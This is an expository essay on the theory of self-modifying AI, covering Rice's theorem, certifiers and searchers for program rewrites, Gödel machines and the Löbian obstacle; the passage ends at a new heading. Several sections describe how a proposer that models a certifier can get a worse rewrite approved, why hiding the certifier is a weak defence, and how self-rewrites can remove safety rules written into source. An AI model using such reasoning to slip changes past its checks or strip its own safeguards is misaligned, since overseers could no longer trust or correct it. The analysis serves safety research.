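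In exchange, the utility function now has to cover every possible physical universe, including those that N does not describe. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life. If some cells in a universe break the game's rules, we could apply the original utility function to the cells that obey them and add a fixed amount, possibly zero, for each cell that doesn't. The revision does not solve the problem of self-trust. Kosoy thought that solving it would require a more sophisticated account of logical uncertainty.

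## Why no general test recognizes every improvement

No program can compute Kosoy's scores, but an agent deciding on a rewrite only needs to know whether the candidate scores higher than the program it would replace. If the score is extensional (it depends only on the function a program computes), no procedure can answer even this question correctly for every pair of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953.

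### Rice's theorem

Properties of programs, like scores, can be extensional. "Outputs 1 on input 0" is an extensional property, unlike "is shorter than a thousand characters". Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". His classes contain sets whose members a program can list. For programs, this means that no procedure that always halts can decide an extensional property, unless every program has the property or none does.

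The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Take a property that a program lacks if it loops forever on every input, and let g be a program that has it. (If the looping program has the property, we use the opposite property instead.) To find out whether program m halts on input x, we write a new program that, on any input y, runs m on x, discards the result, and then runs g on y. If m halts on x, the new program computes the same function as g and has the property. If m doesn't halt on x, the new program loops on every input and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore decide whether any given program halts on a given input, which Turing showed to be impossible.

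If the score is extensional, then for any program p, the property "scores higher than p" is also extensional. The program p lacks this property because it does not score higher than itself. If some other program does score higher than p, the property is nontrivial and no procedure can decide it.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. Program p immediately outputs 0. Program q searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Then q scores higher than p if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A test that correctly compared every pair of programs would therefore settle the conjecture, and would also determine whether any other search ever ends.

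Rice's theorem does not prevent a test from being right about a particular pair, or about every pair of some restricted kind. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

### A candidate that is worse if accepted

Moser and colleagues apply this kind of argument to a certifier, the procedure that must halt and accept or reject a proposed rewrite. Let accept(p, q) be 1 if the certifier agrees to replace p with q, and 0 if it refuses. They define two properties, each of which has to hold for all p and q:

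- The certifier is sound if accept(p, q) = 1 implies that q scores higher than p.
- The certifier is complete if accept(p, q) = 1 whenever q scores higher than p.

A sound certifier never approves a rewrite that fails to improve the program, and a complete one never blocks an improvement.

Suppose some certifier is sound and complete for the score in the Goldbach example, and let p again be the program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that can use its own text and therefore compute accept(p, q). On input 0, q computes this answer and then contradicts it by outputting 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0.

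1. If the certifier accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p. The certifier is not sound.
2. If the certifier rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p. The certifier is not complete.

One of the two must happen, so no certifier has both properties. Moser and colleagues also provide their main proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

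The simple score only makes the argument easier to follow. The general version needs three assumptions. The score must be extensional, so that q gets the same score as whichever program it imitates. Some function must score higher than another, so that q can imitate the worse one if accepted and the better one if rejected. If all programs scored the same, a certifier that rejected everything would be sound and complete. The certifier must also always halt, because q uses its answer to choose which function to imitate.

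The last assumption matters because a certifier that is allowed to run forever on some candidates can accept every improvement on this particular p and nothing else. It runs q on input 0 and accepts if q outputs 1. If q loops on that input, the certifier runs forever too and never rejects q.

The score may also be the expected reward from interaction over a fixed number of turns, which satisfies the first assumption as long as the environment responds only to what the program does. The general proof does not cover scores that are not extensional, such as those that count running time, but the same candidate can sometimes make the certifier fail there too. Suppose a program that outputs 1 scores 1 divided by the number of steps it took, and any other program scores 0. The candidate q still scores 0 if accepted and more than 0 if rejected, and p scores 0, so both contradictions remain. But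 if the score is the length of the program's text, q's output does not affect it, and a certifier can compare the two lengths directly.

### Searchers, coin tosses and hidden code

An agent does not need to judge every candidate, because one good rewrite is enough to make progress. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that receives the program p and the source code of a generator, which produces an endless list of proposals. The searcher must halt and either return one of the proposals or report that it found no improvement. It is sound if any proposal it returns scores higher than p. It is weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

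To defeat it, they build a generator that proposes a program q first and p every time after that. On input 0, q computes which proposal the searcher returns for this list, then outputs 0 if that proposal is q and 1 otherwise. This time the recursion theorem gives the generator access to its own text, which it writes into q.

If the searcher returns q, then q scores 0 and the searcher is not sound. If it doesn't return q, then q scores 1, so the list contains an improvement and the searcher has to return something. But the only other proposal is p, which does not improve on itself. The searcher therefore fails in both cases, even though the list contains only two different programs and the searcher can read the code that generated them.

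Letting the certifier toss coins does not help either. Suppose a certifier accepts every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and everything else with a probability of at most 1/3, and that it halts however the coins fall. For any given p and q, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible, so an ordinary program can try them all and compute the certifier's probability of accepting. For example, if the certifier tosses three coins and accepts after six of the eight sequences, the probability is 0.75. The ordinary program accepts if the probability is at least 1/2 and rejects otherwise. It would then be a deterministic certifier that is sound and complete, which cannot exist. The same argument works for any error limit below 1/2. It fails at exactly 1/2, because a certifier that ignores the programs and tosses a fair coin would meet that limit.

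Hiding the certifier's code makes it harder to build the candidate that defeats it, but the candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues regard secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, and a weak one if the attacker can submit proposals and learn from the verdicts. Changing the certifier's state between decisions does not help, because for every state, some candidate defeats the certifier in that state. Splitting the work among several agents does not help either, because one program can simulate them all.

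The theorem does not apply to a certifier that consults a human, because such a certifier is not a computable procedure in this model. A human may still misjudge the candidates, since people have no general way to tell whether q halts either.

### What the candidate adds to Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues admit that their result about certifiers is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem" and that their tools are classical. They argue that they add an explicit candidate, the result about searchers, and an account of when the guarantees hold again.

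Rice's theorem rules out a sound and weakly complete searcher, even one that can read the generator's code. The paper says the theorem doesn't cover this case, so its result about searchers adds less than it claims. The proof takes two lines, because any such searcher can be turned into a certifier. Given a candidate q, we write a generator that proposes q first and p ever after. The searcher returns q if and only if q beats p, so its answer decides whether q is an improvement on p, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. The paper's explicit candidate isn't new mathematics either, since a well-known proof of Rice's theorem uses the same reversal. It is useful because it describes a failure people can look for, in which the proposer uses the certifier to work out how to get a bad rewrite accepted.

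The Goldbach candidate is a partial answer to the objection that nobody would write a program that misbehaves only because it has been accepted. It doesn't refer to the certifier, yet a general test would still have to judge it. Rice's theorem needs only candidates whose results depend on whether some computation ends, and ordinary programs that run long searches are candidates of this kind.

A self-modifying agent also already has most of what the candidate needs. A successor that inherits its parent's evaluator already contains the code it would have to run. When the proposer and reviewer are separate, the proposer can query the reviewer, learn from its past verdicts, or read its comments. Moser and colleagues note that their construction fails if the proposer has no way to model the certifier. Preventing such modeling rules out only the self-referential candidate, though. Rice's theorem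 still applies as long as the proposer may submit any program.

The objection is correct that a theorem about all candidates implies little about any one system. The theorem does not establish how often a certifier will misjudge the candidates it actually receives, and the certifier may never receive one that it misjudges.

### Sound certifiers that miss improvements

A certifier can be sound by rejecting every rewrite or complete by accepting every rewrite, but no certifier can be both. A more useful sound certifier accepts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof, in a sound theory, that the new program scores higher. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the standard example.

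Moser and colleagues show that any such certifier misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the pairs the certifier would accept by going through all possible proofs. No program can list all the pairs in which q beats p, because this would require listing every p that scores 0, including those that do so because they loop forever. So some improvements are missing from the certifier's list. If only finitely many were missing, we could add them by hand and get a complete list.

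With this score, a proof that the new program q improves on the old program p can be missing only when p loops forever. If q outputs 1, its finished run proves that it does, and if p halts with some other output, its finished run proves that too. The certifier may therefore refuse to replace a program that loops forever because it can't prove that the program does so. With a more demanding score, the proof can also be missing because of the new program. If a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 on *every* input, no proof system covers all the improvements, even on a program that plainly fails, because no program can list all the programs that always output 1.

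A sound certifier must reject the self-referential candidate q, and this rejection makes q output 1, so q is an improvement. Anyone who knows that the certifier is sound can deduce this. A second certifier could run the first and accept q after the first rejects it, but another candidate defeats the second certifier in the same way.

### Time limits and short lists

The guarantees hold again if we judge only a program's behaviour within a limited number of steps. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals to B and fix the number of steps allowed for generating each one. The searcher runs p for T steps, then generates the proposals one at a time, skipping any that take too long to generate. It runs each remaining proposal for T steps and returns the first that scores higher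 than p. With T = 1,000, B = 32 and 500 steps to generate each proposal, the searcher needs at most 1,000 + 32 × 1,500 = 49,000 steps, plus some overhead.

This searcher is sound for the bounded score. It is also weakly complete for the first B proposals if the generator produces each of them in time. The limits can depend on p and on the generator, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts.

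The self-referential candidate fails here because it would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps. It runs out of time and scores 0, so the searcher correctly rejects it. The candidate also can't use a shortcut to predict the searcher's decision within T steps. Otherwise it could do the opposite, and the searcher would be wrong about the bounded score, which we know never happens.

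The same approach works for an agent that interacts with an environment, under stricter conditions. The agent must have finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of turns, and a limit on computing time per turn, after which it takes a default action. The probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a program can compute exactly. The searcher can then check every possible history. The computation required grows quickly, since ten possible observations per turn allow a million histories after six turns and 10^20 after twenty. If the numbers are arbitrary computable reals, no program can decide in general whether two scores are exactly equal. A certifier can still accept a rewrite once it calculates the scores precisely enough to establish a gain of some minimum size.

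### Rising bounded scores and falling true scores

A certifier that is always right about the bounded score can still let the program get worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a program that has 2k tasks. Its true score is the number of tasks it eventually gets right, and its bounded score is the number it gets right within T steps.

The first program gets every task right but idles past the time limit each time. Each rewrite takes two of these slow, correct answers, makes one of them fast and replaces the other with a wrong answer. With six tasks, the scores develop as follows:

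| Program | Right within the limit | Right after the limit | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 rewrite | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 rewrites | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 rewrites | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The certifier accepts all three rewrites, and each one lowers the true score. None of the programs refers to the certifier or is designed to deceive it. A benchmark with a time limit is a bounded score of this kind, so a system that keeps whichever version does best on a benchmark can also accept rewrites that lower its true score.

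A longer time limit would have exposed the loss, since the original would then have scored 6 and its successor 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. It is an open question how quickly a program can deteriorate if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

The damage in this example is limited, however. The true score can never be lower than the bounded score, because every answer that is right within T steps is also right without a time limit. The bounded score rises with each rewrite, and the two scores meet at 3. A test that marks some wrong answers as right, or uses the wrong tasks, does not provide this protection. Whether the final program is really worse also depends on the true score, which here gives full credit for very late answers.

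### Which programs an agent can reach

These limits on judging a rewrite don't restrict what an agent can become. Zhang and colleagues prove that a certain kind of program can reach any source code through a finite sequence of rewrites. They call this theorem the completeness of self-modification, using "complete" in a different sense from the one above.

Such a program consists of a body and a coded description of that body. The body has three parts: a kernel that runs the whole cycle, settings that name the current evaluator and rewriting procedure, and a payload of spare text. In each cycle, the program reconstructs its own source from the description, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the simulation and outputs a successor. Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem once, to show that the first program of this kind exists. Each later rewrite changes the body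 and generates a matching description, so every successor can still read its own source.

The program reaches a target text by repeatedly replacing its payload with the next string in a list of all strings, shortest first, until the payload is the target. It then outputs the target as its successor. It can also replace the kernel in three rewrites. The first copies a new kernel into the payload, the second makes the program start from there, and the third overwrites the old kernel.

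The proof assumes that the program can recover its source exactly and locate its parts, that every procedure it uses halts, that the payload can grow without limit, and that the evaluator accepts everything. The number of rewrites, though finite, can also be very large. Going through all payloads of up to 1,000 bits takes about 2^1001 rewrites.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues choose the rewriting procedure freely in their proof, first using one that goes through the list and then one that outputs the target. But by their own definition, the procedures stored in the program determine each rewrite. A program whose stored procedure returns the source unchanged never changes, so the theorem is false if we read it as a claim about what every program of this kind will do. If we may choose the procedure, a single rewrite is enough and the search through payloads is unnecessary.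 The proof does establish the weaker claim that no part of such a program is protected by the design itself.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no safety rule written into the source is unconditionally secure, because some series of rewrites removes it and the evaluator meant to guard it is also part of the source. A secure rule would need an outside barrier, such as hardware that the program can't write to. However, the rule stays if the stored procedures never touch it and nothing outside interferes. It is harder to be confident of this when the rewriting procedure is open-ended, because no general test can determine whether a program will ever alter a given line.

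### Problems with no fastest program

Even if an agent could reach and judge every program, there might be no best one. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program, however loosely we define "fastest".

His speed-up theorem applies to any measure of cost that meets two conditions. A program's cost on an input must have a value exactly when the program halts on it, and a procedure must be able to check whether that cost equals a given number. Running time and memory both qualify. Let r be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then there is a computable function f such that for every program i that computes f, another program j also computes f, with

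r(cost of j on x) ≤ cost of i on x

for all but finitely many inputs x. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) gives the example of a problem for which any program that takes t steps has a rival that takes only log t.

In this example, using base-2 logarithms, an input that took 2^1000 steps might take 1,000 with the next program and about 10 with the one after that. The speedup can't continue forever for a single input, because the number of steps is a whole number. The theorem can still hold because each new program may be slow on finitely many inputs, and every input is eventually one of them.

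*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) explains the idea behind the proofs. We list all programs and give each a time limit for every input, with much tighter limits for programs further down the list. We define f so that any program that beats its limit too often gets a value wrong. To compute f(x), we run the programs on the list up to number x. If one finishes within its limit and we haven't already ruled it out, we rule it out by choosing a value for f(x) that differs from its output. We need to do this only once for each program, so the first 100 programs affect f on at most 100 inputs. A faster program for f can store its values up to the last of these inputs and then ignore the first 100 programs, which have the most generous limits and take the longest to run. Ignoring the first 1,000 in the same way gives an even faster program.

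It is hard to know how many values to store, because one of the first 100 programs may not have beaten its limit yet, and we can't tell in general whether it ever will. Blum proved in 1971 that, for a large enough r, no procedure can turn every program for f into one that is faster by r, even though such a program always exists. Under suitable conditions, a procedure can find faster programs if we let those programs give wrong answers on finitely many inputs.

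This matters less for a self-modifying agent than it might seem. Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* that not every function can be sped up in this way. The functions in the proofs are artificial, and van Emde Boas knew of no interesting mathematical theory with this property. He also describes the objection that a program is useless in practice if its advantage begins only at enormous inputs. If an agent will only ever face finitely many inputs, there is a fastest program for them, though the agent may be unable to identify it.

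The result changes if we consider only programs that we can prove correct. In *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, Hutter (2001) constructs a program that searches through proofs to find correct programs for a formally described problem. In the long run, it is within a factor of 5 of the fastest of them. This is consistent with Blum's theorem because a program can list all the provably correct programs but not all the correct ones. For a function like f, some correct programs are much faster than any on the list, but an agent that insists on a proof of correctness cannot use them.

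## Proving that a rewrite beats waiting

Hutter's program can look for faster programs, but it cannot change the part of itself that searches through proofs. Its guarantee also leaves out any fixed amount of time this search takes, however large. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) estimates that such hidden slowdowns are typically far greater than a factor of 10^1000 and proposes a machine that could remove them. A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal better than leaving the program as it is.

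### The parts of the machine

The machine has a single life of T steps, and it may not know T in advance. At any time t, its goal is to maximize the reward it can expect from then on:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, including all its software, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. The expectation E reflects what the designers know about how the environment responds. They can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can state it formally. The machine might have collected more reward in the time it spends searching for proofs, and u accounts for that lost reward.

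The initial program p has two parts that run side by side. The solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The searcher looks for a program called *switchprog*, which may overwrite any part of p, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. To construct such proofs, it uses several kinds of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
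- Reward axioms give the costs of instructions and the value of inputs. For example, the total might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms limit how the surroundings can respond. They may say only that the responses follow some computable probability distribution, or they may predict every response.
- Initial-state axioms give the content of the memory at step 1, including p.
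- Utility axioms define u.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.

The searcher tests programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, instead of going through proofs in order of length, because a short program can write a long proof. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In round i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. Suppose a technique with a probability of 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to write the right proof. It first gets enough time in round 20, when its limit is 1,024 steps. All the rounds through round 20 take at most about two million steps in total, not counting the time for clearing up after each test. For harder problems, the search time grows in proportion to the time the technique needs, but the factor of about 2,000 remains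 until the machine finds a better way to search.

A technique can only use fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot write an invalid step into a proof. One instruction turns an observation of the memory into a theorem. Because reading takes time, a technique that calls this instruction at step 7,770,000 might get the theorem that bits 6 to 9 contained 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine can therefore use its inputs in proofs, or run a program and observe the output when that is quicker than deriving it. The instruction will not read any part of the memory that would change during the reading, such as the pointer it is using.

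### A description of the program inside the program

The initial-state axioms must describe p, but p contains the axioms. Schmidhuber therefore stores instructions for reconstructing the initial memory instead of a copy of it, which works for the same reason that a program can print its own text. When a technique requests bits 7 to 9 of the initial memory, the searcher computes them and adds the axiom that they were, say, 010 at step 1.

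This description stays correct after a rewrite because it covers only step 1. The hardware axioms connect it to later steps, so a proof can cover anything the program does, including what the searcher does while it looks for that proof. But a proof that traces the program to step 1,000,000 may need a million lines or more.

### The target theorem

The machine has one bit of memory, *switchbit*, that starts at 0 and becomes 1 only when the machine decides to run switchprog. The target theorem, which the searcher has to prove, is

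u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ].

The symbol ⊕ means that we take the memory at time t₁ and set switchbit to the given value. In words, running switchprog at time t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to run p.

The theorem includes a time, t₁, because a rewrite that is worth making now may not be worth making later. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine checks whether it can still set switchbit to 1 before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. Otherwise, the search continues.

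Replacing a bit also avoids the division by zero that occurs when an agent conditions on an action it is certain not to take. Memory with a 0 in place of a 1 is an ordinary state, and the hardware axioms determine what follows from it even if the machine never reaches it. The environment is the same on both sides of the inequality, so if a supplier has already predicted the machine's choice, the comparison holds that prediction fixed.

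If switchbit stays at 0, the solver keeps working and the searcher keeps searching. The machine may then find and carry out a different rewrite, so the value of waiting includes the gains from any later rewrites.

Suppose a Gödel machine runs a warehouse, has 100 days left and earns one point a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn two points a day but delete the searcher, so switching is worth 200 points. If the machine waits, its searcher will find a program after ten days that earns three points a day, and the machine will switch to it. Waiting is worth 10 + 270 = 280 points, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, even though that rewrite would double the daily earnings. If the rewrite kept the searcher and still led to the three-point program after ten days, it would be worth 20 + 270 = 290 points, and the target theorem would be true.

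### What the global optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem has three premises:

1. The utility function can be stated formally.
2. The axioms are consistent.
3. The machine runs switchprog because it has proved a target theorem for it.

According to the theorem, starting switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Waiting includes the chance of finding later rewrites, so if one of them made waiting the better choice, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber reasons that the searcher could not then have proved it.

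That last step needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. Suppose an environment axiom says that the machine earns 1,000 points whenever it presses a lever, but pressing it actually earns nothing. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine may prove that it should spend its life pressing the lever. The conclusion of the last step follows if the axioms are sound, or at least if every target theorem they prove is true.

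Observations can also make the axioms inconsistent. Suppose an axiom is that pressing a lever always produces points. If the machine presses the lever and records that no points arrived, its theorems contradict each other, and it can then prove a target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some problems of this kind. If the axiom gives the lever only a 99% chance of producing points, a single failure does not contradict it.

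In his account for Serious Science, a popular-science website, Schmidhuber acknowledges that the target theorem seems to refer only to the first rewrite, which may replace the searcher, so later rewrites might be destructive. He answers in *Gödel Machines* that the utility of the first rewrite already includes the effects of all the rewrites that follow from it. If the new program would later ruin itself, the expected utility of switching to it is lower. One proof therefore covers the first rewrite and those that follow, and the machine does not need a second searcher to check the first.

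The successors don't have to keep searching for proofs. If the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, it may delete the proof searcher to save time. It may also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. In this design, only the first proof protects later programs, and it must account for everything they might do.

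In the theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" if it achieves more than the current program would by waiting, given that program's axioms, resources and searcher. It need not be the best program possible. If the warehouse machine's searcher would find nothing else in the remaining 100 days, waiting is worth 100 points. A rewrite that earns two points a day then passes, even if a programmer could have written one that earns five. A poor searcher makes waiting less valuable, which lowers the standard for a rewrite. Schmidhuber states that the theorem holds relative to whichever searcher the designers choose.

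### Improvements the machine cannot prove

Schmidhuber concedes that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, even if it has unlimited computing power. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove a target theorem. He connects these limits to the results of Gödel and Rice and to Blum's speed-up theorem. A real machine also misses improvements whose proofs would take too much time or memory.

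Schmidhuber thinks the design can still be useful despite this. Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events. A proof also only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either exactly. For example, he suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the searcher twice as fast, because the change takes a negligible share of the machine's life.

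Another of his examples starts with a solver that earns no reward during a very long set-up phase. The environment contains a lever, and pressing it repeatedly brings the highest possible reward. With simple axioms about the lever, a short proof can show that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and start pressing.

Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This claim is too strong, because people can draw on assumptions that the machine's axioms do not contain. Anyone who trusts the axioms also believes they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, so a person may be able to justify a rewrite that the machine has to ignore. People also adopt changes because they worked in a trial, and Schmidhuber's own earlier systems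 judged their self-modifications by results.

He offers a relaxed target theorem, in which ≥ replaces >. The machine may then rewrite itself as soon as it can prove that doing so is no worse than waiting, and the optimality theorem is correspondingly weaker. A rewrite that changes nothing important still can't lose any reward while it is carried out, because even a small loss would make it worse than waiting.

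Schmidhuber illustrates the relaxed version with an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. So it makes a small rewrite that sends it to the supermarket and puts off working out the details of the route and its plans for tomorrow. He expects limited rewrites like this one to be easier to justify than complete ones.

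### Why the machine cannot rule out a better future

Fallenstein and Soares question whether a Gödel machine could prove its target theorem. They compare it with their own simpler agent, which takes a default action, the fallback, unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good. A suggester supplies the action and the proof, and a verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the suggester. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent may be able to predict the result fairly easily.

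If a Gödel machine doesn't rewrite itself now, it remains a Gödel machine. To calculate the value of waiting, it has to work out which rewrites its own verifier will approve in the future.

Suppose the machine has 100 turns left and earns 0.4 per turn. It finds a rewrite that would earn 0.8 per turn from now on and delete the searcher. The best possible policy would earn 1 per turn, but the machine has no proof that it should adopt that policy.

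| What the machine does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Rewrites itself now | 80 |
| Waits and never finds another rewrite | 40 |
| Waits one turn, then adopts the best policy | 99.4 |

To prove the target theorem, the machine has to rule out the last row, and the obstacle is that waiting might turn out well. If the machine's axioms are inconsistent, they prove every sentence, including the target theorem for the best policy. The suggester might happen to produce that proof on the next turn, and the verifier would accept it. The machine would then have adopted an excellent policy by luck, and waiting would have been better than rewriting itself now.

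The machine cannot exclude this possibility for a search without a time limit. A systematic search eventually finds every proof, so to exclude it the machine would have to prove that its axioms do not prove a certain sentence. That would show that the axioms are consistent, because inconsistent axioms prove every sentence. By Gödel's second theorem, consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency. The relaxed target theorem does not help, because 80 is less than 99.4.

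The verifier can prove some rewrites strictly better than the fallback, although Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove this of any given action. Their conclusion does hold for many rewrites. In Schmidhuber's lever example, suppose each press earns 1 and the machine has 100 turns left. Pressing from now on earns 100. If the machine waits even one turn, it earns nothing on that turn and can get at most 99 afterwards. The proof requires that the rewrite itself take almost no time, but it needs no assumption about the verifier. It works only because no later policy could make up for the delay.

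A limited life also matters because the searcher can examine only a limited number of proofs in, say, 100 turns. The machine could trace that search and show that it finds nothing better, without proving that its axioms are consistent in general. But unless the machine finds a shortcut, tracing the search takes at least as long as running it, so the proof would be finished too late to avoid the wait. The trace also has to cover every input the environment might send, because proof techniques can read the inputs.

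A rewrite may also avoid the problem by keeping the searcher unchanged. Suppose the new solver earns 0.8 per turn instead of 0.4 and the search continues exactly as before. Any lucky approval would happen with or without the rewrite, and until then the new program would earn 0.4 more per turn. But the machine would have to prove that the two searches run identically. This may be difficult, because proof techniques can read the solver's code, and a different solver may lead to different inputs.

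This argument does not work for rewrites of the searcher, which Schmidhuber especially wanted to allow, because the two searches then differ by design. Even doubling the searcher's speed is not obviously an improvement, because if the axioms are unsound, a faster searcher may find a proof for a disastrous rewrite sooner. To show that the extra speed is useful, the machine needs some reason to trust what its verifier will approve. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that Gödel machines also face the Löbian obstacle: a consistent theory cannot prove that all the conclusions of a successor using the same theory are true.

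A rough probability would be enough to decide the example. If waiting yields 99.4 with probability ε and 40 otherwise, rewriting now is better as long as ε is below about 0.67. Few people would put the chance of a lucky approval near that high. Schmidhuber allows theorems that hold only with a certain probability, because physical hardware makes errors. But a searcher's code and inputs determine what it will approve, so this is a mathematical fact. The standard axioms of probability give such a fact a probability of 0 or 1, even if nobody has worked out which. To use a figure like 0.01, the machine would need an account of logical uncertainty such as the one Kosoy tried to develop.

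### From specification to virtual machine

Schmidhuber's group does not appear to have published a direct reply to this objection, which Fallenstein and Soares raised in 2014. The group had changed the target theorem in earlier work on implementation, but for practical reasons. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described the changes in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, published in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no previous full implementation of a Gödel machine.

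The original specification had three faults. Adding up rewards over future time steps made the utility function awkward to program. The target theorem did not state how switchbit and switchprog were connected. The specification also left unclear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, the rewards and the length of the machine's life.

Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is a description of what a program still has to do. If a program will run A, then B, and then either C or D depending on the result of B, its continuation contains all of these steps, with the choice between C and D left open. Let u(s, c) be the expected utility of running continuation c from memory state s. The revised target theorem is

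u( s, {wait until t; switchprog} ) > u( s, {scheduler} ).

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right-hand side is the value of carrying on as usual. The machine calculates both sides with its current utility function, even if switchprog would install a different one. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that the machine could otherwise rewrite its utility function in arbitrary ways.

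The revised theorem makes it clearer which programs the machine is comparing. But a machine that carries on as usual also searches for other rewrites, so the objection about waiting still applies.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest two ways to search. The machine can derive theorems from its axioms until one of them has the right form. It can also start with a candidate, such as a standard compiler optimization, choose a time for the switch, and run both continuations on a copy of its memory until it settles the comparison or runs out of time. One of these continuations contains the proof search, so running it to the end would take as long as waiting. The machine therefore still needs a proof that settles the comparison early.

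They also claim that adding a searcher to an existing solver is "always harmless". Before the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the processing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. After the first rewrite, the outcome depends on the proof and the axioms behind it. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber themselves caution that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine towards a poor program.

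By 2011 they were building a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose programs can inspect and change themselves. When Luke Muehlhauser asked about the project in the October 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described a working system called Sleight, in which running code can read and alter its own source, its variables and its list of unfinished procedure calls. A program in Sleight can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine.

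Sleight divides its work into very small blocks, and a program can stop to inspect itself between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, the program had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. In Steunebrink's view, the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved.

The proof side was less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs in a form that a program inside Sleight could use. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's design. He did not report that the system had proved a target theorem or carried out a rewrite based on one. It was unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle code that changes while they reason about it, especially when that code includes the prover. He was not optimistic that someone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait for results, and he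 was also working on systems that people would teach and correct as they grew. He named the implications of Löb's theorem as one of the theoretical hurdles that might remain.

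## Why a program cannot vouch for a successor that reasons as it does

Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle for Gödel machines. The problem is easier to follow in the simpler agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, because its default is an ordinary program instead of a continuing search for rewrites. This agent still cannot use the natural argument for handing control to a successor of its own design.

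### A suggester and a verifier

The agent has three parts. The fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. The suggester is a program, possibly very clever and possibly unreliable, that reads the observation and returns either an error or an action with a proof attached. The verifier checks the proof in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid and ends in the target theorem

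EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

This means that after observation o, the suggested action a has at least as high an expected utility as the default action. Otherwise, the agent takes the default action.

Suppose a warehouse robot packs orders in the sequence they arrive, and doing so is worth 0.5. If the suggester proposes sorting the orders by aisle first, with a valid proof that this is worth at least as much, the robot sorts them. If the suggester proposes burning the stock and the proof contains an error, the robot keeps packing orders as they arrive.

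The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of the theory, but the fallback and the suggester must be programs that run.

If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback policy in expected utility. It either takes the fallback action, which gives the same expected utility, or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good, and whatever T proves is true. This doesn't depend on the suggester's honesty or skill. Fallenstein and Soares connect the design with Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback such as doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world, and the suggester is meant to find something useful.

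### A successor of the same design

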